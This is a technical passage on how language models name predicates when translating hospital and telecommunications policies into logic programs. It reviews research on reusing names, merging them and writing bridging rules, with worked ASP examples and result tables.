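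One-place predicates work best when the policy concerns one thing at a time, such as a complaint or conversation. The hospital policy relates patients, records, staff and guardians, so it needs predicates with more arguments.

### Small and compound predicates

The remaining choice is how much meaning to put in one predicate. As with `CuteDog` and `Dog` earlier, rules about `complaint(X)` don't apply to `urgentComplaint(X)` without an extra rule linking the two, which a model translating one passage has little reason to add. Writing `urgent(X), complaint(X)` avoids the problem.

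Similarly, Kim's disclosure could be `mondayDisclosure(e1)` or `disclosure(e1), day(e1,monday)`. Only the second form lets a rule about all disclosures apply without an extra rule.

Small predicates don't prevent synonyms, but they can limit their effect. In an earlier example, a prohibition on disclosing a `therapy_note(R)` never applied because the facts used `psychotherapy_record(R)`. If the rule had used `record(R), therapy(R)` and the facts `record(rec1), psychotherapy(rec1)`, the prohibition still wouldn't apply, but the hospital's general rules about records would.

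Splitting a phrase into separate predicates is wrong when the first word changes what the second one means. A former employee isn't an employee, so `former(X), employee(X)` could let someone who no longer works at the hospital access its records. Similarly, an alleged breach may not be a breach. Each such phrase needs its own predicate, and the list should include the reason.

### Choosing a form

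The table compares the four forms by the kinds of mismatch from the hospital examples:

| Form | Name | Arity | Argument order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, typed signatures | Still possible unless the model follows the list | Prevented if the model follows the signature | Types catch a patient swapped with a record, but not two people |
| Events with a predicate for each role | Still possible, including in role names | Prevented when a fact omits a participant | Role names replace positions, but a model can choose the wrong role |
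| One-place predicates | More likely, because names are longer | Becomes a name mismatch | Prevented |
| Small predicates, combined | Still possible, but often does less harm | Unaffected | Unaffected |

No study seems to have tested which of these forms leads to the fewest mismatches. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues found work that evaluates whether the translated formulas are correct, but none that explicitly evaluates the quality of the symbols used. The experiments on the systems described here don't compare the forms either. Quan and colleagues greatly improved on an earlier system, but both systems used events. Wang and colleagues tested their system without some of its components, but never with ordinary predicates in place of one-place ones.

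A mixture of forms seems sensible for the hospital. Fixed signatures suit lasting relations, such as `patient_of(P,R)`, and conclusions that exceptions test for, such as `withdrawn(R)`. Events suit acts like disclosure, because different descriptions of them mention different participants, and small one-place predicates suit properties of a record. The list should specify the form for each concept, because a rule written with `disclosed(S,R,D,T)` can't match facts written with `disclosure(E)`, even if each form is a good choice on its own.

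## Reusing names while translation is under way

A vocabulary fixed in advance will miss some concepts, and many projects start without one, so the model has to name predicates as it translates. Once it has written `consented(R)` for one passage, it should reuse that predicate in later passages about the same consent. Horner and colleagues tried several ways of showing the model its earlier work when translating the Australian telecommunications code, with disappointing results. A method called MenTaL, which has the model keep a table of concepts as it translates, did much better on short logic problems.

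### The telecommunications code, one passage at a time

Experts had already encoded the code's complaint-handling rules in DDL. Horner and colleagues compared the models' translations with the experts' on 22 passages from clauses 8.2.1(a) to (c). By their count, the experts' version of these passages has 69 atoms (the paper's word for predicates) and 52 rules. They graded the translations on six questions, one of which concerned the reuse of atoms, and counted how many of each model's atoms and rules matched the experts'.

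In the basic setup, each prompt contained instructions, worked examples and one passage. GPT-4o wrote 77 atoms, DeepSeek-R1 84, o3 93 and o4-mini 96. The models gave every atom the right deontic label, such as obligation or permission. But they rarely used an atom in more than one passage, except for `complaint(X)`, which the prompt told them to use.

Some of the surplus atoms were not duplicates. One passage requires suppliers to explain their internal procedures to consumers who are unhappy with the time frames and to those who want a complaint treated as urgent. The experts encoded only the first group. Some models encoded both, and their atom `consumerRequestsUrgent(X)` counted as an error although the text justifies it. However, the difference in totals understates the mismatch. Only 57 of o4-mini's 96 atoms matched one of the experts', so 39 had no counterpart, although its total exceeded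 theirs by only 27.

Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because it seldom came up in these passages, so the study also provides little information about exceptions that depend on it.

Some of the disconnected rules needed more than a shared name. As described earlier, the models wrote `clause8.2.1.c.complied(X)` as a condition for closing a complaint, but no rule could establish it. Clause 8.2.1(c) imposes duties, so a faithful translation concludes that the supplier must do certain things. It doesn't conclude that a supplier who has done them has complied with the clause. The hospital policy would have the same gap if it let staff disclose a record after complying with section 4, and section 4 told them to notify the patient and log the request:

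```
permitted(disclose(R)) :- record(R), complied_section4(R).
complied_section4(R) :- patient_notified(R), request_logged(R).
```

The policy never states the second rule, and nothing in section 4 would lead a model translating it alone to write that rule. In the telecommunications study, the problem persisted even when the models were given several passages. Horner and colleagues conclude that better prompts can't fully solve the problem, and suggest a separate step after translation that repairs references between passages.

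### Showing the model its earlier work

The most complete reminder of earlier names is the whole translation history, so with each new passage, Horner and colleagues gave each model all the previous passages and its own translations of them, formatted as an ongoing conversation. Success scores were slightly lower than with single passages. The researchers suggest that the extra text distracted the models from the current passage.

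Horner and colleagues tried a shorter reminder that listed only the names. Before each passage, they asked the model to try to reuse the atoms on the list, which began with `complaint(X)`, `madeInPerson(X)` and `acknowledgeImmediately(X)`. The models did reuse more atoms, but often where they didn't belong. The researchers saw more invented content and no improvement in the translations, so they dropped the approach without measuring it further.

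In the hospital policy, that would mean using `consented(R)` for consent to join a study, which could release a patient's record to an employer.

Horner and colleagues also put all the passages into one prompt, still divided and labeled, and had the model translate them in a single response. Each cell of the table shows the result for separate calls first, then for the single prompt. For atoms, precision is the share of the model's atoms that match the experts', and recall is the share of the experts' atoms that the model found. A rule counts as a match only if both its conditions and its conclusion match.

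| Model | Atoms written | Atom precision | Atom recall | Rule precision | Rule recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96 → 64 | 59% → 81% | 83% → 75% | 59% → 77% | 58% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 → 58 | 67% → 86% | 81% → 72% | 66% → 74% | 60% → 44% |
| GPT-4o | 77 → 64 | 73% → 84% | 81% → 78% | 68% → 81% | 62% → 56% |

(The researchers couldn't include o3, because it didn't keep its rules separated by passage.)

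All three models wrote fewer surplus atoms but missed more of the experts' atoms. Horner and colleagues report that reuse increased only slightly. They also report, as a serious drawback, that the models often combined several facts into one rule where the text needed separate rules. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 31% fewer atoms but also 34% fewer rules, and GPT-4o's rule count also fell by more than its atom count. For these two models, lost detail may therefore explain the smaller vocabulary as much as consistent naming does.

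By contrast, o4-mini wrote a third fewer atoms but only 8% fewer rules, and the number of rules that fully matched the experts' rose from 30 to 36. Translating everything together therefore improved both the names and the rules for one of the three models. This is a single result on 22 passages, but it's a reason to try the single prompt again with current models.

### Extracting the atoms first

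In another approach, a model first listed the atoms in a passage with a short description of each. A model then wrote the rules from the passage and the list. The first prompt asked for simple atoms without negation in their names, which should have prevented names like `cannotResolveIn15Days(X)`.

It made an exception for atoms likely to become the conclusion of a rule, which could have longer names because a rule has only one conclusion. This exception could itself cause mismatches. For example, a duty to tell the customer about the resolution might become `informResolution(X)`. If a later passage applies "once the customer has been informed of the resolution", the same instructions favor splitting that condition into smaller atoms, which would not match `informResolution(X)`.

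Of the four models Horner and colleagues tried for the first step, extraction, DeepSeek-R1 was the best. With its lists, the pipeline produced 73 atoms when DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the rules and 72 when GPT-4o did. Both totals are close to the experts' 69, but only 49 atoms matched in each case, compared with 56 when either model did everything in one step. Changing the model in the second step made little difference, so the researchers blame most of the errors on extraction.

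Thatikonda and colleagues got mixed results from a similar division. They compared small fine-tuned models' accuracy when writing the predicates and formulas in one output and in two steps. Across four models and four datasets, the separate steps raised accuracy in nine of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five. The largest gain was Qwen3-4B's on ProntoQA, from 51.6% to 64.4%. Their models listed the predicates for a whole problem at once. In the telecommunications pipeline, the list covered only one passage, so it didn't show the model which name had been used for the same thing in another passage.

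### Training on other parts of the code

Horner and colleagues had more success fine-tuning GPT-4o on the experts' encoding of 44 passages from other sections. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote 77 atoms, of which 56 matched. After one round of training with the best settings, it wrote 71, of which 57 matched. Fully matching rules rose from 32 to 36. Fine-tuning reduced the surplus without the loss of recall that came with the single prompt, even though the model still translated each passage separately.

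The training passages come from the same code and the same encoding, so the model could have learned the experts' naming habits and perhaps some of the names. The result was also sensitive to the training settings. Further rounds made the model worse, apparently because it had started to memorize its few examples, and with OpenAI's automatic settings only 42 atoms matched after the first round. This kind of fine-tuning also needs a substantial existing expert encoding, which a hospital starting on its first policy won't have.

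### MenTaL's table of concepts

*Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* introduces MenTaL alongside the SoLT benchmark. As the model translates, it keeps a table with a row for each concept. The row contains the expressions that refer to the concept and the symbol that represents it. For each new expression, the model compares it with the rows and does one of the following:

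- **Extend.** If the concept is new, the model adds a row and a symbol.
- **Reuse.** If the expression means the same as an existing row, the model adds it to that row and uses the same symbol.
- **Refine.** If the expression only partly overlaps with a row, or is a more general or more specific version of it, the model keeps the basic concept as one symbol and puts the rest in another. `PopularShow(x)`, for example, becomes `Popular(x)` and `Show(x)`.

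When the table changes, the model also corrects the formulas it has already written.

The paper's experiments use other logical languages, but the method carries over to ASP. Take three sentences from a hospital policy:

1. "Staff must not disclose a therapy record unless the patient has consented."
2. "Signing form C counts as agreement."
3. "Staff must encrypt every record."

The table starts empty, so the model creates a symbol for each concept in the first sentence and writes:

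```
forbidden(disclose(R)) :- therapy_record(R), not consented(R).
```

In the second sentence, "agreement" means the same as "has consented". The model adds the word to that row and reuses `consented(R)`. Signing form C is new, so it gets its own row:

```
consented(R) :- form_c(R).
```

The third sentence is about every record. A therapy record is one kind of record, so the new expression overlaps with an existing row. The model replaces `therapy_record(R)` with two symbols, `record(R)` and `therapy(R)`. It then writes the new rule and rewrites the first one:

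```
obliged(encrypt(R)) :- record(R).
forbidden(disclose(R)) :- record(R), therapy(R), not consented(R).
```

The finished table is:

| Expressions | Symbol |
|---|---|
| "must not" | `forbidden(A)` |
| "must" | `obliged(A)` |
| "disclose" | `disclose(R)` |
| "encrypt" | `encrypt(R)` |
| "record" | `record(R)` |
| "therapy" | `therapy(R)` |
| "has consented", "agreement" | `consented(R)` |
| "signing form C" | `form_c(R)` |

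Without the refinement, the duty to encrypt records would not apply to a file that the case facts describe as `therapy_record(rec1)`. If the first rule were not corrected, facts that use the new symbols would not trigger the prohibition on disclosure.

Refinement can cause problems in policies because the published algorithm always combines the basic concept with the added word. If a policy mentions employees and then former employees, the algorithm produces `former(X), employee(X)`, with the consequences described in the previous section. Someone would need to tell the model which phrases it must not split.

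### What the table achieved

For the larger models, the researchers put worked examples with such tables in the prompt, and each model then produced its own table along with the formulas. The next table gives results on SoLT's rewritten problems, with ordinary prompting first and MenTaL second in each cell.

| Task | GPT-4 accuracy (%) | GPT-4 SDS | DeepSeek-V3 accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-V3 SDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
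| FOLIO | 44.17 → 68.33 | 0.34 → 0.05 | 22.12 → 61.25 | 0.50 → 0.03 |
| ProverQA | 58.19 → 76.72 | 0.40 → 0.17 | 50.86 → 79.71 | 0.49 → 0.11 |
| ProntoQA | 46.39 → 87.13 | 0.46 → 0.06 | 57.19 → 94.13 | 0.49 → 0.06 |
| Deduction | 71.98 → 82.79 | 0.59 → 0.04 | 59.06 → 80.46 | 0.79 → 0.05 |
| ProofWriter, Prover9 | 65.38 → 91.76 | 0.30 → 0.04 | 53.01 → 87.20 | 0.35 → 0.02 |
| ProofWriter, PyKE | 58.80 → 78.57 | 0.38 → 0.03 | 50.67 → 77.89 | 0.44 → 0.02 |

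GPT-4's average accuracy rose from 57% to 81%, recovering about three-quarters of what it lost when the wording changed. Its average number of surplus symbols per hundred concepts fell from 41 to between six and seven. On ProntoQA, its formulas' consistency with the reference formulas rose from 0.50 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of MenTaL's benefit is unrelated to duplicate names. On the original Deduction problems, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose by seven points with MenTaL, even though the model produced no surplus symbols with or without it. Listing the concepts may also help a model analyze a problem, much as written reasoning does.

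As reported earlier, telling the models to use one symbol per concept, with worked examples, made no significant difference. Logic-LM++, an existing self-correction method that reviews and revises a translation in several steps, also helped little, leaving GPT-4's average SDS at 0.40 and raising its accuracy by less than two points.

MenTaL used 1.3 times as many input tokens and 2.1 times as many output tokens as ordinary translation.

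### Small models need training to use it

Llama-3-8B did not benefit reliably from the prompt. On the original FOLIO problems, MenTaL cut its accuracy from 43% to 24%. The model often failed to follow the worked examples and wrote formulas that the solver couldn't read or run.

The researchers then had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translate 600 problems with MenTaL, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the results. A second version trained on 600 ordinary translations from the same two models. These are the accuracies on the rewritten problems:

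| Task | Ordinary prompt | MenTaL prompt | Fine-tuned, no table | Fine-tuned with MenTaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 10.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 40.4% |
| ProverQA | 44.5% | 37.1% | 51.4% | 67.2% |
| ProntoQA | 37.2% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 75.7% |
| Deduction | 14.3% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ProofWriter, Prover9 | 42.3% | 47.1% | 55.1% | 72.7% |
| ProofWriter, PyKE | 34.8% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 69.7% |

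The model fine-tuned with MenTaL had an SDS of 0.13 or less on every task, while the one fine-tuned on ordinary translations had one between 0.35 and 0.67. However, the ordinary translations came from the original problems, and the paper's description suggests that the MenTaL examples came from reworded ones. If so, some of the improvement could come from practice with varied wording rather than from the table.

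### Why a list failed and a table worked

Both the telecommunications list and MenTaL's table give a model the names it has already used. But the two experiments differ in what the list or table contained, how the model used it, and what the model was translating. They can't show which difference mattered most, though other results make some explanations more plausible than others.

One difference is that the list didn't include the meanings of its predicates. Brunello and colleagues distinguish a signature, which gives only symbols and their arities, from a labelled signature, which also gives their meanings. Anyone can read the signature off a set of formulas, but the meanings must come from elsewhere. The telecommunications list was a bare signature, and a vague one, since every atom had the single argument X. In one of the prompt's worked examples, X seems to stand for a complaint-handling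 process, a piece of personal information and a supplier in the same rule. A model can't reliably determine from the listed atom `acknowledgeImmediately(X)` who acknowledges what.

MenTaL's table doesn't contain definitions either, but each row shows the wording that the symbol covers, which probably helps. The benefit may be small, because scores fell slightly with the full translation history, which also put every name beside the passage it came from. But the history was much longer than a table, and its length could have cancelled out the benefit.

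The list also became less relevant as it grew, because it included every earlier atom and most had nothing to do with the next passage. In a logic problem of five or six sentences, by contrast, almost every row of the table matters. Irrelevant names did little harm in the fine-tuning study described earlier, where adding predicates from five other formulas lowered performance by only about one percentage point. But those models had been trained to choose from lists, and their lists always included the right name. The telecommunications models often needed a name that wasn't on the list, and the message encouraged them to reuse one anyway.

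The `MISSING` instruction in the hospital's schema prompt gives the model an option when the schema lacks a predicate it needs. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) uses a simpler option when translating the steps of a written argument. The model may use only the predicates in the premises and conclusion, with the same spelling and arity. If they can't express a step, it must return an empty formula.

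Revision is another possible explanation. The telecommunications study had no step for correcting earlier atoms, so a poor name stayed on the list and could be reused. MenTaL replaces such names and updates the formulas. The weak results of Logic-LM++ suggest that revising without a table does little to improve naming, but the researchers never tested a table without revision.

The two methods were also tested on different kinds of text. The 22 telecommunications passages needed 69 atoms and some legal judgment about how to divide them, while SoLT's problems are short and have known answers. With MenTaL, the model was given the whole problem as it built its table, whereas the model using the list was given one new passage. Nobody has tried MenTaL on a long legal text or a bare list on SoLT, so the effects of the method can't be separated from those of length and difficulty.

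The studies also looked for different faults. Horner and colleagues noticed atoms in the wrong places, which SDS can't detect. MenTaL's higher accuracy suggests that these errors didn't happen often on SoLT, but a short problem rarely contains two ideas as similar as consent to treatment and consent to disclosure.

The comparison with plain instructions is cleaner because it used the same problems and models. Having GPT-4 write down which expressions belong together worked, whereas telling it to be consistent and showing it consistent translations did not. That is a good reason for a naming policy to keep the source wording beside each name, even if the experiments don't show how much each part of the table contributes. Newer models may also handle a long list or history better.

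### Retrieving only the relevant names

A long policy will eventually fill the table with hundreds of rows. Horner and colleagues suggest showing the model only the earlier atoms most relevant to a passage. They also suggest giving earlier atoms only to the extraction step, so that the step that writes the rules can correct mistakes. They tested neither idea, and there seems to be no published test of selective retrieval on legal or policy rules.

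The closest recent work is in mathematics. *MathForm* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One module checks whether the translation needs anything from Mathlib, Lean's large library of formal mathematics. If so, it searches for a few key concepts and keeps the top two results from each search. A second module then writes the formal statement from the original text and those results. According to the paper, this design brings the output closer to Mathlib's standard representations.

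Mathlib's definitions exist before translation starts. A table that a model builds from a policy as it translates is less reliable, because a retrieval error can add a duplicate name. If the search misses `consented(R)`, the model may create `agreed(R)`, and the next search may find only the new name. *PolicyKG*, the closest example that deals with policies, also relies on names that people supplied. Its model selects from a registry of names and synonyms, and a later step corrects any names that don't match. Replacing the registry for its original policies with one for the GDPR increased the number of GDPR rules with the expected property name from 1 to 11 out of 15.

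For the hospital, each row of the table could contain the information the schema prompt gives for a predicate and the passages where each wording occurred. Before the model translates a passage, a program would search the definitions and wordings for related rows. It should also fetch the rows for any section the passage refers to and for the rule the passage qualifies, since an exception must conclude the exact predicate that the rule tests for.

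Searching with the passage alone will sometimes fail because of indirect references like "such consent", so the program needs to search with the surrounding text too. It should also return close alternatives along with the best match. A model given only `consented(R)` may use it for consent to a research study, while a model also given `study_consent(P,S,R)` can compare the two definitions. Keeping only two results per search could leave out the predicate the model needs.

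When the model proposes a new name, the program should compare it with the whole table, including the rows that the search didn't return. Refinements need similar care, because they can change rules that a lawyer has already approved.

Reusing names this way is also somewhat slower than rule-by-rule translation, because a passage can reuse only names that already exist. A reasonable compromise is to translate the definitions and general prohibitions first, since later exceptions have to connect to them. The model can then translate the remaining passages in parallel batches, with new names compared after each batch.

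## Merging or linking names after translation

The other approach is to let the model name predicates freely and reconcile the names afterward. All the translation calls can then run in parallel. Someone who already has formulas translated one rule at a time must either do this or start again. Horner and colleagues propose reconciling the names for the telecommunications code by clustering similar atoms.

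Merging replaces several names with one throughout the rule set. A bridging rule keeps the original names and derives one predicate from another.

### How NL2UNIFOL merges names

Magnini and colleagues published their merging system, NL2UNIFOL, in July 2026. It works in eight steps:

1. A language model translates each sentence into first-order logic without seeing the others.
2. A parser collects every pair of predicate name and arity.
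3. A program describes each predicate by its use. If the formulas contain `withdrawn(ana,rec1)` and `withdrawn(leo,rec2)`, the description states that "withdrawn" relates something like "ana" or "leo" to something like "rec1" or "rec2".
4. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the semantic score.
5. The program compares spellings using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into the other. It rescales this into a string score, where 1 means that the names are identical.
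6. It combines the scores, with a weight α between 0 and 1 for spelling:

```
similarity(i,j) = [(1 − α) × semantic(i,j) + α × string(i,j)] × same_arity(i,j)
```

7. It links two predicates if their similarity exceeds a threshold τ. Predicates connected by any chain of links form one group, which graph theorists call a connected component.
8. The most frequent name in each group replaces the others in every formula.

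The last factor in the formula, the arity mask, is 1 if the predicates have the same arity and 0 otherwise. Constants go through the same process without the mask.

The descriptions in step 3 may often contain little information. The translation prompt instructed the model to avoid constants unless a sentence required them, and where a position contains only variables, the description just lists it as "a logic variable". Two such descriptions differ only in the predicate's name.

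To illustrate the grouping, suppose the hospital's rules contain three predicates. `patient_agreed(R)` and `patient_consent(R)` both mean that the patient agreed to disclosure of record R, while `treatment_consent(R)` means that the patient agreed to the treatment described in R. The table uses invented scores with α = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, the values the researchers chose for predicates.

| Pair | Semantic | String | Combined | Linked? |
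|---|---|---|---|---|
| `patient_agreed`, `patient_consent` | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.901 | Yes |
| `patient_consent`, `treatment_consent` | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.907 | Yes |
| `patient_agreed`, `treatment_consent` | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.805 | No |

The first combined score is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.901. The last pair clearly fails the test, but `patient_consent` links to both other predicates, so all three get the same name.

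The researchers had no list of correct merges to help them choose α and τ. They tried 220 combinations and scored each one:

```
S = C × (1 − R)
```

C is the number of groups with at least two names. R is the number of merged predicates, divided by the largest number that any combination merged. The second factor is included because lowering the threshold creates new groups at first, but then chains of links start to join those groups together. The score is higher when there are many small groups, whether or not the names in them belong together.

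### Results on nutrition sentences

The test used 748 sentences about nutrition from MALLS, a dataset of English sentences paired with formulas. Qwen 2.5 7B translated them using 1,170 different predicates. Merging renamed 307 of these, leaving 863. The three researchers independently judged each replacement, and the majority judgment counted.

| Judgment | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
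| Valid | 141 | 45.9% | `BalancedMixOfProteins` → `BalanceOfProteins` |
| Too general | 46 | 15.0% | `ContainsVitaminC` → `ContainsVitamins` |
| Too specific | 22 | 7.2% | `ContainsProtein` → `IncludesLeanProteins` |
| Part of the meaning lost | 21 | 6.8% | `ProvidesEssentialVitaminsAndMinerals` → `ContainsVitamins` |
| Different kind of thing | 32 | 10.4% | `Healthy` → `HealthyDiet` |
| Different meaning | 39 | 12.7% | `BalanceOfFruits` → `BalanceOfFats` |
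| Opposite meaning | 6 | 2.0% | `HealthyFats` → `Unhealthy` |

Magnini and colleagues treat the last three categories, which together make up 25.1% of the replacements, as severe and the others as milder. They suggest that a name that is too general may not be an error in some uses. In a policy it usually would be an error, because exceptions often depend on the distinction that the general name removes.

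Nobody ran a solver on the merged formulas, so it isn't known whether merging led to more correct conclusions. The researchers also judged only the merges the program made and didn't count the synonyms it failed to merge.

The system wouldn't repair most of the hospital's mismatches. `withdrawn(R)` and `consent_revoked(P,R)` have different arities, so the system gives them a similarity of zero and doesn't merge them. Its formulas have no functional terms, so it has no step for matching `share(R)` with `disclose(R)`. It doesn't handle swapped arguments either, and merging can make those harder to find. Suppose one rule tests for `withdrawn(P,R)` and another concludes `revoked(R,P)`. Before a merge, a reader could spot the two names in the list of predicates. After it, the second rule concludes `withdrawn(R,P)`, and the list shows a single predicate with two arguments.

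### What a wrong merge does to the hospital policy

Take the three consent predicates from the worked example and suppose that the policy uses one of them:

```
forbidden(disclose(R)) :- record(R), not permitted(disclose(R)).
permitted(disclose(R)) :- record(R), patient_agreed(R).
```

A patient has agreed to an operation but not to any disclosure, so the facts are `record(rec1)` and `treatment_consent(rec1)`. The solver correctly concludes `forbidden(disclose(rec1))`. If the program renames all three predicates `patient_consent`, the answer set becomes:

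```
record(rec1)  patient_consent(rec1)  permitted(disclose(rec1))
```

The hospital may now release the record of anyone who agreed to treatment. Merging can fix a missing exception, but it can also create a false one, as using `consented(R)` for consent to a research study did.

Wrong merges can also create conflicts. Suppose staff must disclose a transferred patient's record to the new hospital and may never discard a record:

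```
obliged(disclose(R)) :- record(R), transferred(R).
forbidden(discard(R)) :- record(R).
:- obliged(A), forbidden(A).
```

If a tool that also merges act names replaces `discard` with `disclose`, the program has no answer set for any transferred patient. The hospital will notice this error, but it may never notice the false exception, because the resulting permission looks ordinary.

Merging opposites is worse still when one of them is defined by the absence of the other, as in `open(R) :- record(R), not sealed(R)`. Merging `open` into `sealed` gives:

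```
sealed(R) :- record(R), not sealed(R).
```

This rule has no stable outcome for a record that nothing else seals, because it derives `sealed(rec1)` exactly when `sealed(rec1)` is absent. One such record leaves the whole program without an answer set.

A falling number of predicates is therefore poor evidence that merging has worked, and so is a low Symbol Dispersion Score.

### More careful ways to choose merges

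One response is to merge only near-identical names. *FOL-Proof* (2026) compares a model's formulas with ones that a grammar of English produces. It matches two predicates only if they have the same arity and their names differ only in capitalization, underscores or word form, such as `saw` and `see`. It doesn't match synonyms or predicates with reordered arguments. Its matching is also one-to-one, so a tool for removing duplicates would have to relax that condition. A script with similar rules could clean up names as in the copyright experiment, but it wouldn't merge `withdrawn` and `revoked`.

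Looser matching still leaves many names unmatched. *Quizzing the Translation* (2026) aligns a model's predicates with those in a reference formula by exact match, word form, shared substrings and embeddings. When models chose their own names, 71–78% of formula pairs contained differing names, and the alignment resolved only 59–65% of the differing symbols. When the models received the reference predicates in advance, every name matched exactly. If a predicate that matters to the comparison stays unresolved, the system gives no score. A policy assistant could similarly withhold an answer and refer the case to a person.

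A different clustering rule can prevent long chains. *GrOIL* (2026), which builds catalogues of concepts from text, uses average linkage, where two groups join only if the average similarity between their members is high enough. In the consent example, `patient_consent` and `treatment_consent` join first because they are the most similar pair. The average similarity of `patient_agreed` to these two is (0.901 + 0.805)/2 = 0.853, which is too low for it to join. This prevents the chain, but it still merges the wrong pair and separates the two real synonyms. Clustering can't correct this error because the similarity scores themselves rank the wrong pair above the right one.

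A language model can check each proposed merge instead. Most work on this concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. The relations are much like two-place predicates, and a model that extracts them freely produces duplicates such as "profession", "job" and "occupation". Researchers call the cleanup canonicalization. *SocraticKG* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a program groups relations by embeddings, shortlists likely matches by meaning and shared words, and prompts a model to identify the synonyms.

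In *Extract, Define, Canonicalize* (Zhang and Soh, 2024), a model first writes a definition of each relation. A program uses the definitions to find the closest relations already in the vocabulary. A model then sees the definitions, the triple and its source sentence, and picks one of those relations or "none of the above". Two annotators judged whether the resulting triples were correct. The table compares the original triples with those produced by CESI, an older clustering method, and by the new method.

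| Dataset | Relations: original / CESI / new | Correct triples: original / CESI / new |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 529 / 280 / 200 | 98.2% / 72.4% / 95.6% |
| REBEL | 667 / 307 / 225 | 90.3% / 50.4% / 86.7% |
| Wiki-NRE | 204 / 114 / 106 | 90.9% / 75.3% / 89.8% |

The new method merged more relations than CESI while losing far less of their meaning. CESI had combined "place of birth", "place of death" and "cause of death" into a single relation called "date of death". The model's check probably helped, but the new method also used written definitions and a more recent embedding model, which may also have contributed.

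These results don't transfer directly to rules, because a triple can be correct even if its relation is too general. In one of Zhang and Soh's examples, the University of Burgundy has a campus in Dijon, and the extracted triple gives Dijon as the university's location. The triple is true, but a rule about campuses wouldn't apply to it.

*AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem when merging labels for types of things. The model may merge two labels only if neither is a kind of the other, so "movie" and "film" become one type while "documentary film" and "film" stay separate. The prompt also lists the relations each label occurs with most often. A later stage arranges the types in a hierarchy, with documentary films under films. The system detects inverse relations, such as "directed" and "was directed by", and swaps the types of their arguments when it works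 out which types each relation can connect. NL2UNIFOL has no comparable step.

In tests without a starting hierarchy on the Wikidata part of a benchmark, 54–59% of the system's types exactly matched the reference types people had chosen. Most of the others were broader or narrower versions of the reference type, and fewer than one in ten were unrelated.

A model may also approve replacements that most human judges would not. When Magnini and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the same 307 replacements, it accepted 177 as valid, compared with 141 for the human majority. It put 61 in the severe categories, compared with 77 for the human majority.

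The original names should be kept, whoever decides on the merges. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) gives each relation a standard label and a place in a hierarchy but keeps the specific label for inspection. For a rule set, a file listing each old name, its replacement and the affected rules would make it possible to undo a wrong merge.

### Bridging rules

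A bridging rule avoids the need to undo anything, because the original formulas don't change. Deleting the rule restores the previous program. These rules would repair mismatches from the earlier hospital examples:

| Needed | Found instead | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|
| `therapy_note(R)` | `psychotherapy_record(R)` | `therapy_note(R) :- psychotherapy_record(R).` |
| `permitted(disclose(R))` | `allowed(share(R))` | `permitted(disclose(R)) :- allowed(share(R)).` |
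| `forbidden(disclose(R))` | `forbidden(share(R))` | `forbidden(disclose(R)) :- forbidden(share(R)).` |
| `withdrawn(R)` | `consent_revoked(P,R)` | `withdrawn(R) :- consent_revoked(P,R).` |
| `withdrawn(P,R)` | `withdrawn(R,P)` | `withdrawn(P,R) :- withdrawn(R,P), patient(P), record(R).` |

The second rule reconnects the consent exception. The third exposes the conflict between the duty to send a transferred patient's record and the court's seal, so the program no longer has an answer set. The fourth drops the patient argument, which NL2UNIFOL can't do. A bridge can also add a missing argument if another predicate supplies it, as in `withdrawn(P,R) :- withdrawn(R), patient_of(P,R)`.

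The last rule works only because patients and records are different kinds of things. The corresponding rule for guardians, `guardian(G,P) :- guardian(P,G)`, would make every patient the guardian of their own guardian, so nine-year-old Leo could consent to the release of his mother's record. When both arguments are people, someone has to correct the swapped formula or fact directly. If the reversed version has its own name, a bridge such as `guardian(G,P) :- has_guardian(P,G)` is safe.

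Language models can write such rules. In *LLM-ARC*, Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 models translate FOLIO problems into ASP and add background facts that the text leaves out, such as that managers are employees. One added rule is `german(X) :- german_politician(X)`, which prevents the kind of gap described earlier between `CuteDog` and `Dog`. The prompt allows an added rule only if it is always true and uses no new predicates. The best version of the system answered 88.3% of the problems correctly, but the researchers didn't measure how much the added rules contributed.

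### One direction or two

Unlike a merge, a bridging rule can run in one direction only. Suppose the hospital bars vehicles from its courtyard, except ambulances:

```
forbidden(enter(X)) :- vehicle(X), not ambulance(X).
vehicle(X) :- ambulance(X).
```

The second line is true because every ambulance is a vehicle. Adding its reverse, `ambulance(X) :- vehicle(X)`, makes every car an ambulance, so the prohibition never applies. Merging the two names has the same effect, because the first rule would then require X to be both a vehicle and not a vehicle.

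For exact synonyms, bridges in both directions do no harm:

```
withdrawn(R) :- revoked(R).
revoked(R) :- withdrawn(R).
```

These two rules can't establish a withdrawal by themselves, because an answer set requires a non-circular derivation for every atom. If another rule or a fact establishes either predicate, both hold. With only the first rule, a condition that tests for `revoked(R)` would miss anything recorded as `withdrawn(R)`.

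It is dangerous to link opposites in both directions with default negation. Someone might try to connect `consented` and `refused` like this:

```
consented(R) :- record(R), not refused(R).
refused(R) :- record(R), not consented(R).
```

Each line may look reasonable, but for a patient who has said nothing, the program now has two answer sets, one with `consented(rec1)`, which permits disclosure, and one with `refused(rec1)`, which forbids it. An assistant that requests a single answer set from the solver could release the record or withhold it, depending on which one it receives. The constraint `:- consented(R), refused(R).` is enough to prevent a record from having both, and it doesn't derive either one when the patient has said nothing.

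For acts, the right direction depends on the deontic operator. Emailing a record is one way of disclosing it, so a ban on disclosure also bans email, and a duty to email is also a duty to disclose:

```
forbidden(email(R)) :- forbidden(disclose(R)).
obliged(disclose(R)) :- obliged(email(R)).
```

The reverse of the first rule would turn a ban on email into a ban on all disclosure, including in person.

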